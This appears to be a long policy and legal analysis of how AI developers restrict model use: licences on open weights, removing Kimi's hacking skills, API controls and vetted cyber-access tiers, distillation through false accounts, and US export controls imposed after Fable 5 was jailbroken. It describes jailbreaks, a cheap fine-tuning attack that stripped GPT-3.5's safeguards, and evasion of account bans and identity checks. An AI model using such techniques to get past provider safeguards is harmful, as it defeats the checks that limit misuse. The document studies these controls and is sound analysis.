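Copying a copyrighted work without permission is normally illegal, so its owner can license copying on conditions and take legal action against people who copy it without permission, even if they never agreed to any terms. If copyright doesn't protect model weights, it provides no basis for enforcing conditions on copying them.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, because it requires a human author and an algorithm sets the weights. Even if engineers' choices of data and training methods counted as authorship, the weights might still be unprotected because they are functional, more like a machine part than a text. The opposing argument is that engineers make many decisions that shape the weights, and Chae and colleagues note that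 no court has settled the matter.

Even if model weights are validly copyrighted, breaking a licence term isn't necessarily copyright infringement. US law distinguishes conditions, which limit the permission a licence gives, from covenants, which are only promises. Breaking a condition can be infringement, while breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract. In 2010, in a case about software that played the game World of Warcraft automatically, a US appeals court held that a breach counts as infringement only if it is connected to one of the owner's rights under copyright, such as the right to make copies. A rule about redistributing weights has that connection, but a ban on using them to run a power grid might not.

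Without copyright, a publisher would have to rely mainly on contract law, which has several drawbacks:

- A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who gets the weights from a friend or a file-sharing network may have agreed to nothing.
- US courts are often sceptical of terms that a website merely links to without clear notice, as Chae and colleagues point out.
- The publisher usually has to prove a loss, which is difficult if it gave the model away.
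- Federal copyright law may override some contract claims, according to Henderson and Lemley.

Trade secret law is little help either, because published weights aren't secret. The gate is therefore more useful as evidence of consent than as a barrier. If an employee enters her name and clicks to accept, her employer will find it harder to argue that it never saw the terms.

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had tried to enforce such terms in court by seeking damages or an injunction. Companies had suspended some accounts, but that only works against people who use a model through the company's own service.

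### How restrictions disappear along the way

Even honest users may never see the original terms if someone earlier in the chain has dropped them. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected licence information on 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets. They then searched GitHub for Python code that used any of about 9,100 popular models and confirmed about 136,000 projects that did.

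A study of 362,424 links between a model and a project that uses it found conflicting licences in 35.5% of them. In nearly all of these, the project had a permissive licence and the model did not. A project can use several models, so 35.5% is not the share of projects with a conflict. Where the model had an AI-specific licence, such as Llama or RAIL, the project kept the same type of licence in only 0.4% of links.

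These figures show that developers rarely pass the terms on, but they are little evidence of misuse, because the study compared licence files. The EU's licence checker, which has no rules for AI-specific licences, flagged only 3.2% of the links. Many of the conflicts may be harmless. For example, a programmer might put a permissive licence on her own code, which fetches Llama from Hugging Face. She has arguably failed to include Meta's terms, but anyone who runs the code still has to go through Meta's gated download. Jewitt and colleagues estimate that the projects could fix 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence.

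Derivative models are a more serious problem because they often contain altered copies of the original model's weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about two million models on Hugging Face, finds the same drift from restrictive licences, such as those for Llama and Google's Gemma, to permissive ones. It suggests that market and social pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action. Someone who downloads a derivative may see only the permissive licence and never learn that the original publisher banned, say, military use.

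### Who does comply

Large companies take the terms more seriously. Databricks, which offers AI models to business customers, lists the licence and use policy for each Llama model and makes customers responsible for following them. CrowdStrike, a security company, reproduces Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License* in its product documentation. Such companies employ lawyers to read licences, have assets a court could seize, and would be embarrassed by a public dispute with Meta. A bank wanting to use Llama for something the policy forbids would probably ask first or choose another model, so Meta would not have to sue. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

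This is the best argument for such licences, though it also means they mainly bind the users least likely to build malware. They may also have some influence on smaller developers by stating what the field considers unacceptable. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes RAIL licences as valuable for expressing such expectations but insufficient on their own to control harm.

A licence can also give a platform grounds to remove a model. In August 2023, Hugging Face received a takedown request concerning China's president, Xi Jinping, and its staff publicly cited section 4 of the underlying project's licence to justify removal. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) notes that the request was partly redacted and its source unclear. Takedowns are quick and cheap because they don't need a court ruling. The case suggests that platforms can use licence terms to suppress political satire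 as easily as to remove dangerous models.

### Changing the model before release

A publisher can also make a model less capable of harm before anyone downloads it, rather than rely on promises. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 that it announced in October 2026. Moonshot found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had grown steadily as training continued, although nobody had tried to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

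Moonshot then tested how removing the security material affected the model's hacking ability. It gave the model the source code of real programs, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. To pass, the model had to use the flaw to run code of its choice within three attempts. A version trained with the security material succeeded in 90.5% of tasks and the released version in 81.0%, so removing the material doubled the failure rate. The released version still did much better than the original K3, which succeeded in only 33.3% of tasks, while a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

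The reduction applies to every copy, including those of people who never read the licence, and Moonshot doesn't have to detect misuse. But it affects defenders as well as attackers, whereas a licence can in principle distinguish between them. It may also be reversible. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights are now public, so someone with enough computing power could put security tasks back in through further training. The language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without dangerous biology resisted long attempts to restore the knowledge, but hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

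Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The level it considers acceptable will therefore rise as closed models improve. Safety may not have been its only motive. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find software vulnerabilities. In July, the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Moonshot therefore has reasons to show both governments that it can be careful, regardless of what its licence requires of others.

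## Access through an API and vetted-user programmes

When Moonshot cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, it had to do so for everyone, because anyone can download the weights. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can help a hospital's security team with something it refuses to a stranger, and can reverse either decision the next day. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described this approach as an emerging way to release AI safely, in which people use a model through an interface the developer controls, without learning enough about it to build an altered version.

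Shevlane begins with the difficulty of publishing only part of a model. People who know enough to use a model for good purposes usually know enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate replies. Users who found substitute code online could then generate every kind of reply, including offensive ones, while other users could generate none.

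Keeping the weights gives a provider several powers that Meta loses once someone has downloaded Llama:

- *Logs.* It can record requests and answers, and search them later for signs of misuse.
- *Filters.* It can check a request before the model answers and block it.
- *Rate limits.* It can cap how much each account asks, which slows down anyone trying to copy the model.
- *Account closure.* It can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, or withdraw a dangerous ability from everyone.

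In the earlier model, logs raise p, the chance of catching a breach, and account closure puts V − O at risk. A filter works more like the output check in a data enclave, because it can stop a breach before it happens.

Shevlane adds that these controls last only if customers can't modify or copy the model. Letting customers fine-tune it through an API is therefore risky. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20 and without access to the weights. But the examples passed through OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI had a chance to refuse the fine-tuning job.

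Some early API terms covered the products that customers built. Developers who built applications on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had to meet safety standards. Shevlane reports that OpenAI wanted to avoid open-ended chatbots but would probably have accepted one that only answered mathematics questions. OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022.

### Cambridge Analytica's promise to delete

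Facebook had already shown how API terms can fail when nobody checks them. Its API let outside developers build apps that collected data about the people who installed them and, until 2015, about those people's friends. Around 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz app to collect such data. About 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook later estimated that the app might have exposed the data of up to 87 million people, or about 320 per installation.

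Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, although Facebook's terms forbade it. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, admitted to British MPs in 2018 that the company had not read the app's own terms.

The Guardian reported on the data transfer in December 2015. Facebook removed the app and got written assurances from Kogan and Cambridge Analytica that they had deleted the data, but it didn't inspect their computers. In March 2018, newspapers reported that copies still existed, and Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica. Facebook could cut off an app's access to the API at any time, but the data was already on other people's machines, as at UK Biobank.

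In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over a wider set of privacy violations. The settlement also required it to cut off developers who failed to certify that they followed its policies. This made Facebook's threat to withdraw access more credible, but Facebook still relied on what developers said about themselves.

### From a public model to a vetted one

AI companies now give different users different levels of access. Suppose a security engineer wants to know whether attackers could exploit a newly published flaw in her company's software. Answering her might require writing a working attack that a criminal could also use.

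Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. If a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and Anthropic tells the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, and most of those sessions were probably harmless. If one session in 10,000 were a real attack and the classifiers flagged 5% of all sessions, at most one flag in 500 would be correct. Answering with a weaker model is a much more reasonable response to such a flag than banning the user.

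Outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that reliably gets past the safeguards, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that they can be caught.

*The identity-checked account.* The engineer can apply as an individual to have some of the filters relaxed. Anthropic asks for government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. For its equivalent programme, OpenAI requires a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for logging in. It withdraws approval if she later removes the key.

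An organisation can apply for wider access by proving what its security team does. Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is the same model at the same price with some safeguards lifted. The products therefore differ mostly in who is allowed to buy them. In an example OpenAI gives for GPT-5.5, a request to demonstrate a known flaw gets a warning or a refusal with an offer of safer help under the default safeguards, but the same model builds the demonstration for a user with trusted access.

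Providers have good reason to check the customer as well as the request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, apparently to develop medicines, but the same work could have produced poisons. The classifiers let most of it through, as designed. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably detect a user's intent in such technical work, and that only users it has vetted should have access to frontier biology capabilities.

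Anthropic's vetting began with Project Glasswing, announced on April 7, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that companies including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase could use Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, for defensive security work and share what they learned. About 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws within two months, and that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before getting access.

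Both companies have since replaced hand-picked partners with application schemes. The table gives their main levels as of early December 2026.

| Level | Who can apply | What they must show | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity, the nature of their security work, secure logins | Help with malware analysis, incident response and confirming flaws |
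| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity and a suitable use | Fewer refusals on some models, but usually not the newest |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | A record of authorised security testing, background checks on staff | Help with simulated attacks and writing exploits |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Case-by-case review | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and specialised cyber models |
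| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | A need to test critical systems, reviewed with the US government | Help with testing systems such as power grids and aircraft |

### What participants promise, and who checks

Participants in OpenAI's Daybreak programme promise to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into products for customers. Anthropic's rules are similar, though a security firm can get separate approval to serve clients. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's staff operate the model and the client sees only the finished work. A company officer has to sign off on the application.

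The provider can check some of these terms directly. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a company using the developer console that exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users loses the extra access in all its project areas until the number falls. An area also stays inactive until its login settings meet the requirements. These conditions very probably change what customers do, because a customer that ignores them can't use the model.

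The provider relies on documents for other terms. A small testing firm must show that it has been in business for a year, employs at least two people with recognised certificates and has done recent work for a client. Companies only have to attest that they run background checks on staff. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. The model can't verify this approval during the work, since an authorised test and a real break-in can involve the same commands. Logs help an investigator afterwards, and Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain data. But some organisations are exempt from retention, which lowers p for customers who may have very powerful access.

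The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also lists reasons to refuse a well-intentioned applicant. Someone might divert the access, or a government might compel the applicant to hand it over. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

### Outsiders on the first day

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the programme. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group had reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access two weeks later.

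Anthropic said it was "investigating a report" of access through a vendor's environment. This wording suggests the company learned of the problem from journalists, though it may have known something earlier. Glasswing's terms for partners would not have prevented the breach, because it came through a vendor working for Anthropic.

David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The leak formula from the discussion of Llama gives a similar result. If 3,000 people could use the model and each had one chance in 1,000 of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95%. The consequences were milder than in Llama's case because the group could use Mythos but, as far as anyone has reported, did not get its weights, so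 Anthropic could still cut off its access.

### Copying a model through false accounts

Distillation is training one model on another's answers. US AI companies forbid customers to use it to build competing models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 false accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts also broke its regional rules.

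That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A rate limit on each account would therefore do little unless the provider could tell that the accounts belonged together.

Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic's figures in the table cover different periods and count exchanges that can be long or short, so they can't be used to rank how much each company learned.

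| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, as reported in June | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba, as reported in September | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
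| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's first campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model being trained. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic published no start dates for the other February cases. A US government advisory dates Moonshot's activity to at least mid-2025 and DeepSeek's to late 2024, so DeepSeek may have been copying American models for over a year before Anthropic's disclosure.

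The campaign that Anthropic first attributed to Alibaba lasted 45 days, and Anthropic described it to US lawmakers in late June, about three weeks after it ended. The September figure for May to July is more than 120 million exchanges higher than the figure for that campaign. Either Alibaba continued on a much larger scale, or Anthropic had initially missed most of the traffic. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

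OpenAI made a similar complaint in a memo to a congressional committee on February 12, 2026, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Reuters' report in The News. Just Security reports that OpenAI also accused DeepSeek employees of developing ways round its access restrictions. OpenAI had first raised the problem publicly about a year earlier, in early 2025.

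Both companies benefit commercially if governments act against Chinese rivals, so some independent support is useful. In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), said in a joint advisory on distillation that six named developers had copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. But the advisory has errors. For example, the models it says DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.

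Closing accounts is a weak sanction here. If a replacement account cost $50, replacing all 24,000 would cost the three developers $1.2 million, while building a leading model costs hundreds of millions. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells Chinese customers access to American models, often for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Its intermediaries can get past even live identity checks. Students, programmers and hobbyists also buy from them, so the market would survive if every AI developer stopped buying.

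Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and, when it asks for an identity check, bans accounts that fail. It also has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training. The government has done less. In April it promised to explore ways to hold the companies accountable, but Uren notes that it then held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist, to avoid a conflict with Beijing.

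Stronger restrictions on the model itself had more effect. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were available only to vetted users. Vetting seems to protect a model from copying better than an open API with a list of rules does, but it keeps out nearly everyone.

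### When the customer is an AI developer

Nearly all these terms are use restrictions. They cover what customers ask the model to do and how securely they keep their access, because a provider can see these things and might be blamed for them. But many customers build AI themselves. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which all joined Glasswing, train their own models. So does Cursor, a coding tool that also offers its customers Claude and GPT.

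Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's vetting programme appears to make an AI developer's own safety practices a condition of access. A Glasswing partner had to keep its access to Mythos secure, but seemingly did not have to let anyone evaluate its own models or publish a safety framework. The ban on training competing models does apply to developers, but it protects the provider's business and applies regardless of a developer's safety practices.

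The security rules come closest to a conduct condition. Background checks and secure devices may protect other parts of a customer's business, and a developer that adopts them could guard its own weights better as a result, but a provider has no reason to check whether this happens.

Providers could go further and offer their best models for AI research only to developers that submit their own models to outside testing. AI models now do a growing share of the work of building new ones. Alibaba, for example, used Claude to develop training environments and study model designs, according to Anthropic's September report. A developer that depended on a provider's model every day would have a lot to lose if the provider ended its access, which it could do at any time. The provider would still need an evaluator to determine whether the developer had kept its commitment. The developer could also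 switch to a rival's model, as Zhipu did, unless the leading providers imposed the same condition.

### Researchers on the wrong side of the filter

The controls also block people doing legitimate security and AI safety research. In April 2026, the security practitioner Helton (2026) reported in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that asking Claude's coding tool to find interesting patterns in some configuration options triggered Anthropic's new safeguards. When Fable 5 launched, the weaker model answered most biology and chemistry questions. Anthropic planned to give a small number of biologists a version without those filters.

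Independent researchers have fewer options than companies. They can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but the higher levels generally accept only organisations. They can also lose approval without having done anything wrong. After a technical fault in its identity checks, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to apply again. The advisory from the US agencies recommends subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, so a researcher whom a provider wrongly suspected might unknowingly publish results from a degraded model.

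Researchers who test a provider's safeguards also risk being sued or having their accounts suspended, because their work can look like misuse. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to do either to researchers who act in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. A university or another independent body could decide who qualifies, so that a company couldn't quietly exclude its critics. A malicious user could pose as a researcher, but the company would still have logs and could require researchers to register before they began.

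Even with a protected account, a researcher sees only a model's answers. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits also need access to a model's inner workings. Shevlane suggests two ways to provide this without handing over the weights. A researcher could send the developer an analysis program, which the developer would run on the model before returning the results. Or approved researchers could get a more detailed interface if they agreed to keep certain information secret. Either way, the developer would choose who examines the model, unless an outside body made the decision.

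Facebook restricted its API after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and many honest researchers lost access to data along with the dishonest ones. The European Union has since tried to take decisions about researchers' access away from the platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence and data security and can then require a very large platform or search engine to give them data. The procedure has been open since October 2025. It covers research into the risks those services pose in Europe and does not include a general right to examine language models.

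## Export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026

A government can overrule an AI company's choice of who may use the models on its servers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department withheld permission for Anthropic to serve foreigners until the company had strengthened its safeguards and made promises about future models. Few other frontier developers have accepted conditions on their conduct to regain something they needed.

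### From release to shutdown

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited AI developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lobbying had reportedly shortened this period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

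A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

Within days, officials heard that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way past Fable's safeguards. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that they heard this through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model.

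At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic failed to comply, and the law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to do so.

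This was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence, without first making a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had often used such letters to stop particular chip sales to China, but never for anything this broad.

### How a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

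US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Lutnick's order therefore covered a bank in Paris and a French student in Boston, unless the student was a permanent resident. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would have shut out the bank but not the student. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to establish the citizenship or residence status of every user, including those who used the models through another company's product. If officials had counted each foreign user as one violation and imposed the maximum civil fine, Anthropic could have owed about $374 million for mistakenly serving 1,000 of them.

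Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available. The legal risk is enough to explain this decision, which resembles the overcaution that Hamdani expected from gatekeepers under strict liability. Reddie suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it collects this information, it could apply a similar order more narrowly.

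### The models return in two stages

On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what criteria he would use to lift the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Anthropic's technical staff meanwhile negotiated with officials almost every day.

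On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials could control who had it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

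He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. But he kept the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), which quotes this condition, points out that he set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

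### Two accounts of the jailbreak

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account, as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that a jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and ordered the controls only after it refused. In his letter, Lutnick described the danger as use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

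Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a congressional committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. Semafor reported a separate worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That worry might help explain why the order covered Mythos, since the Amazon researchers had bypassed safeguards on Fable.

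Anthropic gave its account the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It described the flaws as minor and already known. On June 30 Anthropic added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned.

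By then it had tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak had only entered a "safety margin". It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifiers and still obtain only routine defensive help.

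Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. They can't show what the same technique might have obtained from Fable on harder tasks that weaker models would fail. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it had a strong commercial reason to reach that conclusion, and the government has published no evaluation for comparison. By Anthropic's account, researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce's own experts thought well of the safeguards Lutnick had considered inadequate, although strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

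### Changes, duties and intentions

Lutnick's letter of June 30 listed Anthropic's commitments only briefly. Anthropic published a longer version the same day. The table sorts the main commitments by how firmly they bind the company.

| What Anthropic did or promised | Type | What a check could establish |
|---|---|---|
| A new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | Change already made | Government testers can try the technique |
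| Early access for government evaluators to models and their safeguards | Checkable duty | The government knows when it received a model |
| Rapid notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse | Checkable duty, in part | Officials see the reports they get, but not any that are missing |
| Threat reports sent to the government before publication | Checkable duty | Officials can compare the dates |
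| Staff and a "significant" amount of computing power for joint research | Between a duty and an intention | Officials can see what they receive, but Anthropic named no amount |
| Work towards a common, voluntary industry standard | Statement of intent | A draft shows effort, but other companies have to agree |

The classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Its 99% success rate applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. If it blocked exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and the company could also notice an account that kept trying.

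Early access is the most important promise about future models, but its wording leaves Anthropic a good deal of freedom. It applies to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic doesn't say who decides whether a model qualifies or how many days the evaluators will get. Anthropic also doesn't promise to delay a release if they object, so Commerce would have to threaten new controls to stop one. Neither side has disclosed exactly what they agreed, so the actual terms may be stricter.

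### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, granted by Congress, lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in BIS's own regulations, lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for fearing that risk, but finds no precedent for using the second power against all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries.

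It is also doubtful that Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Fable. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, and the weights stay on the server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release" of technology, which the law requires for a deemed export. The critics' case rests on several points:

- BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.
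- The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distilling a model from its answers shouldn't turn every answer into a release of the model.
- BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing treated remote use of software as outside export control.
- In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access. It would hardly have needed to if BIS already had that power.

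BIS's November rule on rented chips fits the critics' reading, since it controls shipments of hardware and not the rentals themselves.

Rozenshtein describes a better argument for the government. Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some cyberattack tools are controlled. If Fable wrote a working attack for a foreign user, the answer might be an export. But most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks, so Commerce could justify a ban on all foreign access only by showing that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous ones. The legal dispute therefore depends partly on the factual dispute about the jailbreak.

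Commerce would have had a clearer case for controlling the model weights, but BIS was no longer enforcing the Diffusion Rule's classification of them. Since API customers never receive the weights, such a control would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein notes that the company might have needed some of those researchers to fix the fault. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds for dangerous models in a temporary category of its control list, so that every developer would know in advance whether its models were covered.

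The four members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law on emerging technologies requires. Kessler later told the committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review, and that letters of this kind don't need it.

*Free speech.* Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on June 23 after losing access to Fable 5. It argues, among other things, that the model provides "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from government control. That protection belongs to a different statute from the one Lutnick used, but according to the Harvard Law Review essay, the export rules contain a similar exception for widely distributed software, and Anthropic could plausibly have relied on it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers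 it unclear whether weights count as speech but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system. American courts generally expect clear standards and quick access to a judge when officials license speech, and Lutnick's order included neither.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed its case, so the courts may never decide whether the controls were lawful.

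### Who should be able to stop a release

Many of the order's critics want the government to have some power to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived, provided that outside assessments supported its use and the law guarded against favouritism. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects that the president could use a secret power to reward friends and punish opponents. It recommends that Congress allow temporary restrictions on models, subject to disclosure and court review.

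Kessler told the committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". A private letter is faster than a new regulation, and officials may not have months to consult the public if thousands of people are already using a dangerous model. But that urgency justifies only a short emergency order, and Commerce could still have published its reasons and criteria afterwards.

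Reddie doubts that export controls suit the task, because they were designed for things that cross borders, while a hosted model stays where it is. He also thinks a model that nobody can jailbreak is not yet possible. Anthropic made a similar objection on June 12, warning that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, it would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers.

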